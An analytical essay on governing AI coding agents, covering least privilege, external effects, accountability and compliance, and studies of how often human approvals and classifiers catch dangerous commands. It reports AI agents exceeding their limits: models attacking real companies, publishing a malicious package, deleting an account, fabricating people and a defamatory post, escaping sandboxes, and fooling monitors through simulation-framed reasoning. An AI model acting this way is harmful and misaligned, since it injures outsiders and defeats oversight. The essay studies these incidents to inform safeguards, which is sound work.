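Most companies can get much of the benefit without such a system. They can remove stray keys from the machines where agents run, then create a read-only login and another that can write only to branches. If an engineer at $100 an hour spends four hours on setup and an hour a month on maintenance, this costs $1,600 in the first year. If losing the production database would cost $50,000, the work pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by 3.2 percentage points. A team whose agents already hold production keys could plausibly achieve that. Someone with a hobby project and nothing worth $1,600 to lose can reasonably skip it.

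## Effects on people outside the team

In step 10 of the database repair, the agent emails customers about the slowdown. A key that can only send email would satisfy least privilege for this step. The agent couldn't delete anything with that key, but it could still falsely tell every customer that their data had leaked. That would be an external effect, since the customers are outside the team that set the task.

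People outside the team may work for the same company. In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

### Separating it from the other criteria

An action can have a large external effect even if it is easy to reverse or needs very little access.

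| Action | Can the team reverse it? | Access needed | Effect outside the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file with no copy | No | One folder | None |
| Rebuild a test environment | Yes | An administrator's key, in some companies | None, if it goes to plan |
| Publish a blog post | Only by deleting the post, which people may have read | One blog login | Readers, and anyone the post names |
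| Release a software package | Only for people who haven't installed it yet | A key for one package | Every machine that installs it |
| File a bug report | Yes, by closing it | A free account | The time of whoever reads it |

An agent with limited access can still affect people outside its team by releasing a package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that a Claude model had published a malicious package during a security test. The model needed only an ordinary account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one that belonged to a company the model had no information about.

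Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. A faulty release of an established package would spread much further. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, gets about 130 million downloads a month, according to one of its volunteer maintainers in the post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026).

A bug report from an agent damages nothing and anyone can close it, so the work it creates for maintainers is easy to overlook. If each report takes half an hour to check and one in twenty is useful, it takes volunteers ten hours to find each useful report, while an agent can file another twenty in minutes. Shambaugh writes that Matplotlib's maintainers already struggle to keep up with a surge of low-quality contributions that coding agents have made possible.

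### The argument from consent

Someone who lets an agent run freely on a personal laptop has accepted the risk of losing the files on it. It is harder to justify the same choice when other people bear the loss. The argument has three premises:

1. People may accept risks to their own systems.
2. They may not accept risks on behalf of others who haven't agreed.
3. An agent that acts outside the team exposes such people to risk.

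It follows that a user's willingness to let an agent run unsupervised doesn't justify its actions towards outsiders.

In the Matplotlib case, for example, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Shambaugh in February 2026. Its operator, who later came forward anonymously, had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but did not protect other people. Shambaugh reports that when the agent mentioned a comment from another developer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

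The first premise is sound, but it applies to fewer systems than it seems to, because few business systems hold only the user's own property. For example, when PocketOS lost its production database, the people at the rental counters lost their bookings.

The second premise needs a qualification, since outsiders do agree to some things. Customers who sign up for a service expect notices about it, and open-source projects invite strangers to propose changes. But these invitations have conditions. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code who can demonstrate an understanding of the change, so its invitation doesn't extend to an agent working alone.

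Taken literally, the third premise would rule out almost everything. Even loading a web page uses a little of someone else's computing power, and nobody asks permission for that. The argument therefore applies only above some threshold of harm, and people will disagree about where to set it.

A stronger objection is that companies have let automated systems contact outsiders for decades. Nobody approves each order confirmation, and many teams publish releases automatically once the tests pass. If those practices are acceptable, the objection goes, an agent's email shouldn't need a person's approval either.

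I think the objection refutes the strict version of the argument, which would require a person to approve every outward action. But in the older systems, people made the important decisions beforehand. Someone wrote the order confirmation and decided that it goes to whoever has just placed an order. Someone usually merged the code that the release program publishes. An agent may write the message and pick the recipients during the task, before anyone has considered either. If it only fills in an order number on an approved template, it needs no more supervision than the old mailing program did. A person should review the action when its content or destination is new.

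Even then, an employee who approves an email has not obtained the customers' consent. The approval does mean that someone has thought about the customers before they receive the email. A company can also protect them without an approval prompt, for example by giving the agent no way to send email.

### The same push to two places

Pushing a company's code to a public repository leaks it, even though the files and the command can be the same as in a routine push to the team's private repository. The agent may need no extra credential.

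An agent can expose a file to outsiders just by changing where it sends it. At Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do. A public link would have gotten the report to a colleague, but anyone else who found the link could have read the report too.

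Anthropic chose this example for an announcement promoting the automated check, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this. But the log that includes the cancelled job also contains a similar case, in which an agent prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it on a public site.

Destination is a useful test partly because a program can often look it up. A repository's host records whether it is public, but deciding whether a report is confidential may take judgement. Anthropic's check now looks up whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted before allowing it.

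If a company can check only one thing before an agent sends something out, it should probably check where it is going. But the destination alone isn't always enough to decide. A correction to a public manual belongs in a public repository, while a customer's home address doesn't belong in a company-wide chat channel, even though it's internal. A private repository can also become public later, along with its history.

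### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

The Matplotlib case began when MJ Rathbun opened a pull request for an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible minor speed improvement (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the pull request. Matplotlib sets such issues aside so that new programmers can learn how to contribute, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than the change itself would have taken.

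The agent responded by publishing a post about Shambaugh. It had researched his code contributions and searched the internet for personal information. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that it later admitted AI had fabricated. It took the article down, but an archived copy survives. The maintainers decided that the code had little value because the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running it.

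Nobody has established how much of this the agent did unprompted. Shambaugh found that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post 8 hours in. He considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that someone was typing each command, but the operator could have told the agent beforehand to retaliate against critics. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator denies ordering the attack, says they did not review the post before the agent published it, and describes the project as a "social experiment". They left the agent running for six days after the post.

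If the operator is telling the truth, they might have stopped the post had they read it first. If not, a permission prompt would not have protected Shambaugh, because the operator wanted the post published. Requiring the user's approval protects outsiders only when the user cares what happens to them. Projects therefore need their own defences, such as rules on who must vouch for a contribution.

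### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's September 2026 account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes what happened when models were wrong about where their actions would land. Each model was taking part in an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic found four incidents:

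- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, then used credentials from one of the systems that had installed it to enter a security firm's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
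- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to enter a third party's machine.

Developers other than Anthropic have also been affected. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test.

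The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in July, although it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press for the code's approval, but a maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

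### Whether to trust an agent's view of its reach

In July, Anthropic argued that its models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably", because they had been wrongly told they were offline. In September it withdrew much of that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

The new explanation came from experiments in which researchers took the results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 clearly identified such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original had to raise the question unprompted. But the original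 wasn't just silent on the question, since it described what it saw as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions.

A more accurate view of its situation did not reliably change what the model did, either. The researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

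Opus 4.7 made a different error, about permission rather than whether its target was real. When the researchers interrupted replays to question it, it identified the target as real 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have authorization 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorization, it always answered that nobody had. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched that system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

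The research model noticed its mistake and stopped, but it seems less of an exception than this suggests. When the researchers replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it puts on its public products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it also tested models on simulated software and data-engineering tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Newer models are clearly better on this test, although simulated results are hard to interpret for models that behave worse when they think they are in a simulation.

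The same error also occurs in a milder form in ordinary coding. One of the honest mistakes Anthropic lists for its agents is treating a shared resource as if it existed only for testing. I don't think a company can rely on an agent's belief about how far its effects reach, even when the agent is trying to be careful, because the agent may be wrong, or may be right and go ahead anyway.

A second AI model that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning described the situation as a simulation and the monitor therefore treated the actions as causing no real harm. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A check on external effects should therefore look at what the agent is sending and where.

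Telling the agent its limits helps, but the effect fades. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. A network rule that blocks every destination not on a list doesn't fade. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If a coding agent needs some outside access, a person can choose the destinations on the list, and the agent should be unable to add to it.

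## Who answers for a change

Suppose that in step 7 of the database repair, the agent drops a column that looks unused, and the column turns out to hold customers' loyalty points. Someone at the company has to tell customers what happened, someone has to pay for the lost points, and someone may have been able to prevent the loss. They need not be the same person:

- **Answerability** is the duty to explain a decision and the reasons for it. Here it might fall on the head of the database team.
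- **Legal liability** is what a court can make someone pay or suffer. The company may owe its customers compensation even if nobody there knew about the column.
- **Causal control** is the power to have made things turn out differently. The employee who started the agent had some of it, and so did whoever gave the agent permission to change the table.

Different kinds of liability require different amounts of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that civil liability for damage often requires only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The law can therefore determine who pays for the loyalty points without deciding who deserves blame.

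Accountability combines answerability with bearing the consequences, which might mean a lawsuit but more often means an awkward meeting.

### The argument for human approval

The case for keeping people involved on these grounds runs as follows:

1. Someone must answer for a consequential change.
2. An agent can't, because nobody can sanction it.
3. A person can fairly answer only for what they knew about and controlled.
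4. So a person must perform or approve every consequential change.

If this argument is sound, it holds no matter how reliable agents become, because an agent that made only one mistake in a million changes still could not answer for that mistake.

People sometimes accept that nobody is to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society bears the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. But a company that loses its customers' points can't easily appeal to bad luck, since the company, not its customers, chose to use the agent. At the very least, someone at the company owes them an explanation and a repair.

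A company can shut an agent down or cancel its credentials, and a developer can retrain the model. These steps may prevent a repeat, but they don't compensate anyone, and a company can't count on the threat of them to make an agent careful. An agent can explain itself on request but, as in the PocketOS case, its explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

Matthias's paper is most relevant to the demand for knowledge and control. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users learn what to expect from the operating instructions, even unwritten ones, and this transfers control from the manufacturer to them. Matthias argues that machines that learn during use break this arrangement. Suppose an office lift that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor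 for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory, and the user couldn't have predicted it either. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, in which the machine has caused harm but nobody had enough control over it to be fairly blamed.

Coding agents mostly don't retrain themselves while they work, but their users still can't predict each command. A good track record doesn't remove this problem because, as Matthias notes, statistics about how most lifts perform don't guarantee how a particular lift will perform.

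The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. A company that lets an agent drop columns knows it could drop the wrong one, even though the company doesn't know which or when. That knowledge is enough to make someone answerable for granting the permission. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it is the main one for a company deciding what its agents may do.

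Matthias also considers closing the gap by having a human expert verify everything the machine does. The example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose, since nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. This is a good objection to having people approve all of an agent's actions, but a much weaker one to having them approve three a day.

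### Managers and distant control

A bigger problem with the argument's last step is that managers answer for work they neither perform nor approve. The head of a database team chose the engineers, set the rules they work under, sees the results and can tell them to stop. That is usually enough to make it fair for the head to answer for a lost column.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar conclusion from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners want to preserve "meaningful human control". They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough for this, because the person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They also argue that the person doesn't need to be close to the action in time or space. They propose two necessary conditions instead.

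The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons, so that it would act differently if those were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that appears to distinguish wolves from huskies but is detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gives good results until it is given a photograph of a husky in snow. An agent that judges database tables by whether any code mentions them has the same weakness. It will usually be right, but it would delete the old orders whether or not the auditors needed them.

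The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The decision that makes them responsible can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be too impaired at the moment of a crash to be responsible for the driving, but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink. Likewise, a manager who gave an agent an administrator's key in January can be responsible for a deletion the agent makes in June.

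An engineer's approval can help with tracking only if the engineer knows about the auditors. Tracing doesn't require anyone to approve the individual action.

The comparison with managers has its own weakness. An engineer about to drop a column might check with the finance department first, because a mistake could be embarrassing or get them fired. The head of the team relies on that caution without noticing. An agent may check too, but not to protect its job, so the head needs other safeguards, such as a credential that can't drop columns or a test on a copy of the database.

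Accountability requires a named owner with real control, but a person doesn't have to make every change by hand. The owner has to know what the agent can do, be able to change its permissions or stop it, and have the time and skill to follow what it has been doing. For some actions, the owner can decide everything important in advance. For example, if the owner sets a rule that the agent may add a database index at night after testing it on a copy, they can answer for an index they never saw. But no general rule can settle whether anyone still needs a particular column, so someone has to check before the agent drops it.

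### Blame without control

A company can also make the mistake of naming someone who has no real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the public and the press tend to blame the human operator nearest to an automated system when it fails. The paper calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

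The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is one of Elish's main cases. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full throughout and misled them, and they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

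In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Much of the attention still turned to the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Some reports suggested that the driver had been looking at a phone. But research on pilots has long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine that usually works, so Elish questions whether the role was reasonable.

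Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the machine. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. Elish describes how people assign blame but doesn't measure how often they get it wrong, which a few famous accidents can't show.

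It is easy to see how a permission prompt could create a moral crumple zone. Imagine an engineer who has approved forty prompts since lunch and now sees one asking to run a change called `cleanup_customer_fields`. Refusing would stop the change, so the engineer has causal control. But nothing on the screen mentions loyalty points, and each refusal holds up a colleague. If the points disappear, the log will show the engineer's name next to the approval, and the company will have a culprit without having had a real check. (Amazon's verdict of "user error" in the Kiro dispute might be a case of this.)

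Before a company relies on a signature, it should ask whether the signer could have found the problem in the time available and could have refused without suffering for it. If the signer had no real choice but to click "allow", responsibility belongs with whoever designed the process.

### What compliance rules require

Many companies require two people for a sensitive change, whoever writes it, so that no single party both makes and authorizes it. This rule is called separation of duties. Someone who could both alter the code that calculates refunds and release it could quietly send refunds to a friend. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) explains that with two people, both would have to collude to hide what they had done. A second person may also catch honest mistakes.

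That standard, known as PCI DSS, covers companies that handle payment card data. Several of its clauses bear on coding agents.

| Subject | What PCI DSS requires | What that leaves for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Custom code, before release | A review that looks for security flaws, and corrections before release | The review can be manual, automated or both |
| Manual code reviews, if a company uses them | A knowledgeable reviewer who didn't write the code, then approval by management | Writing the code |
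| Release to production | Separate roles for production and earlier environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live | Work within one role |
| Access rights | Approval by authorized personnel | Preparing the request |

For a manual review, anyone who is formally accountable for releases can give management approval, provided they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. An ordinary change therefore involves three people. A small team may let one person hold several roles if it adds other safeguards, such as a separate account for each role.

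Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law from 2002, is less specific about code. It concerns the reliability of listed companies' financial reports and makes senior executives answer for controls they don't operate themselves. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists segregation (or separation) of duties and general IT controls among the key concepts. These general controls cover program changes and access to programs and data, according to the software vendor TIBCO's *Process Elements*.

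PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that US auditors follow when they audit a company's financial controls, tells them to start from the financial statements and concentrate on the areas of highest risk. They needn't test a control whose failure couldn't plausibly cause a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to investors. An auditor would probably care who approved a change to the program that records revenue, but not who approved a new button colour.

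The web hosting company Vercel uses an AI model to sort proposed changes by risk and merges many of the low-risk ones without a human reviewer. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the company argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review".

The text of PCI DSS supports this as far as code review is concerned, since it explicitly accepts automated reviews. The risk-based approach to Sarbanes-Oxley audits also fits poorly with the idea that a person must read every change. But the claim is easy to stretch too far:

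- An automated review under PCI DSS has to look for security flaws and check that the code follows secure coding guidelines. A model that labels a change "low risk" has decided who should look at it, which is a different job. A company would need another tool, or another step, to do the review itself.
- Dropping manual review doesn't remove the separation of roles or the need for authorized people to approve access rights.
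- A company that has told its auditors that a second engineer approves every change has to keep doing that until it formally changes the process.

Vercel also reports that it stayed compliant with SOC 2 throughout. In a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant examines a service company's controls, such as those for security. Reassuringly, Vercel involved its head of governance, risk and compliance from the beginning, but the post includes no auditor's opinion of the new process.

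At Vercel, 52% of approvals came with no documentation when human review was mandatory, so an auditor would have found only a name and a time for them. Every change now gets a written assessment that quotes the relevant code. This makes a decision easier to explain afterwards, but it doesn't identify who has to explain it when a low-risk label turns out to be wrong.

### Rules that don't depend on reliability

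For the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, *AI Coding Assistants* allows an AI assistant to find a bug, reproduce it, write and test a fix, and commit the fix with a detailed message. But the assistant must not add the line "Signed-off-by". A contributor uses that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits the code must review all of it, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. In the kernel's procedure for bugs, the assistant "must never send anything itself".

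The rule grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, who treated human accountability for contributions as non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to document the consensus but did not commit to enforcing it. Someone could presumably sign off on code they hadn't read, and the maintainers might never find out. But the maintainers would still know whom to ask about the code, and that person would have made a false statement under their own name.

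A better model wouldn't weaken this rule. An agent might compare new code with existing programs far more thoroughly than any person could, and its findings could help the person signing, but it still couldn't give a legal undertaking. The rule would change only if the law changed or the project wanted something different from the certificate.

Teams on GitHub can require that someone approve each pull request before it is merged. When GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, creates the pull request, the person who assigned it the task can't give that approval, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, which dates from the agent's public preview in 2025.

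GitHub in effect treats the person who asks Copilot for a change as an author, so their approval doesn't count toward the required total. Otherwise, an engineer who can't approve their own code could ask Copilot to write it and then approve the pull request as a reviewer, satisfying the team's two-person rule without involving a second person. The restriction makes sense even if Copilot writes perfect code, because the danger is a bad request. It applies only if the team has turned on required approvals.

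### A second agent as the second approver

Another agent could approve the change instead of an engineer. It would read faster, wouldn't get tired and might know more about security, but whether it adds a real check depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the agent that wrote the code.

Suppose the writing agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 of every 100 changes. A reviewer that misses a tenth of those mistakes would let through 1 bad change in 1,000. But a reviewer built on the same model may have the same blind spots, and if it misses 80% of the mistakes, 8 bad changes in 1,000 get through. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewing agent should be judged by how often it catches the mistakes the writing agent actually makes, not by its accuracy alone.

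*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for agents to check one another. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit of $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. The paper compared one agent working alone with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

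The teams often gave up more safety than the single agent did, and more capable models didn't reliably make them safer. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

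Review by other agents didn't consistently bring teams back to the level of a single agent, even in versions that told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The researchers tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review each other and sending everything to the project manager. In each arrangement, a coder couldn't finish a piece of work until the reviewer approved it.

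Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

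The most effective arrangement made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and had the project manager write a safety specification. That coder was an agent, so the study is not evidence that only people can provide a useful check. It suggests that an agent told to look after the whole result may do more good than one that only approves a colleague's part.

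The study is limited evidence about approvals. It measured how teams traded safety against cost, not whether a reviewer would stop an agent from deleting a database. It used only Claude models and didn't test human reviewers, who also diffuse responsibility. A reviewer model from another developer might have different blind spots, but that would need to be tested.

Even with a very good reviewing agent, it would still be unclear who answers for a change. Auditors face a similar choice when deciding whether to rely on other people's work. Under the PCAOB's standard, they assess both competence and objectivity, and can't use work from someone with little objectivity, however competent. An agent's objectivity depends largely on who controls its instructions. If the engineer who wants a change can also edit the reviewing agent's prompt, that engineer controls both making and approving the change.

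A company can have a second agent review the code and still preserve separation of duties. Someone other than the requester should own the reviewing agent's settings, including the list of changes it may approve alone, and should answer for the changes it approves. The index in step 7 may need no other human involvement. The reviewing agent should pass the decision about the column of loyalty points to a person who can find out what the column is for.

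## When a person's check is worth its cost

Having a person decide about the loyalty points protects customers only if that person is likely to notice the problem. When Anthropic made automated checks the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous command.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

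Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's permission classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both checks would have stopped 943 commands, so adding the person to the classifier raises the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to spot as well.

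Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may reflect a change in which testers were still answering, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read.

The testers had little reason to worry about what they approved, because they were not working on their own systems and wiping a practice environment might have harmed nobody. An engineer who would have to explain a lost database would probably check more closely. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also sells the alternative to manual approval, and it published these figures to justify the new default.

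Developers may not review their agents' actions more closely when the stakes are high. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without close review. Even among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was 61%. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

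Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for severity. Harm that was at least this severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

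This is weak evidence that the classifier caused the difference, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes personally, and anyone who follows that advice does their riskiest work under manual approval. Flagging can also distort the comparison, because if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode, the harmful share of that mode's flagged sessions drops even if the number of harmful sessions stays the same. Anthropic found the same gap at every severity level it tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation but solves neither problem.

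### Why people miss rare dangers

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. A classic remedy was to make operators write the readings in a log, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "allow" to approve a coding agent's action takes even less thought.

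Bainbridge also points out a contradiction in the operator's job. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Someone who uses a coding agent because they don't know how to restructure a database is in the same position when the agent asks them to approve a restructuring.

Divided attention adds to the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes for attention. A developer who writes code in one window while an agent asks for permissions in another is in that situation.

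People searching images are also much more likely to miss a target that seldom appears, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of the images, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Experts also miss more targets when those targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later examined all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The effect can be larger for very rare targets. The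 Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Reading a command is a different task from searching an image, so these percentages don't apply to command review. But a developer who has seen hundreds of harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

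Wolfe's group tried two obvious remedies, having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly, but neither increased the number of rare targets they found. Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, did help, but they also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* takes a similar approach by planting extra targets. A company could likewise plant fake dangerous commands among real prompts and tell people when they miss one. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to artificially raise a system's apparent failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it, but a developer on the fiftieth prompt may need to trust it somewhat less.

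Fleck and Mitroff (2007) are more optimistic in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, attributing many misses to hasty responses that people correct when given the chance. That suggests a simple change to permission prompts. The tool could hold an approved command for a few seconds so that a user who clicked too fast can cancel it. This would help with slips, but not with commands the user doesn't understand.

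### Where a person's attention does more

People stopped a much larger share of an assistant's unrequested actions in a study where such actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of those seven, compared with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The difference in frequency is only one possible reason for the gap, because Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language.

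For another group in the same experiment, a model screened the actions first and passed ten of them to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants still approved 46% of the seven, so directing a person's attention isn't enough by itself. Some may have liked the idea of a lounge pass even though they hadn't asked for one. But a company that sends every blocked action to a person for a final decision should expect that person to reverse some correct blocks.

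Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission prompts. The figures show that people are willing to read a plan and object to it, which is more than the experiment shows about prompts. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure how many more dangers users catch in plans. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and most individual commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

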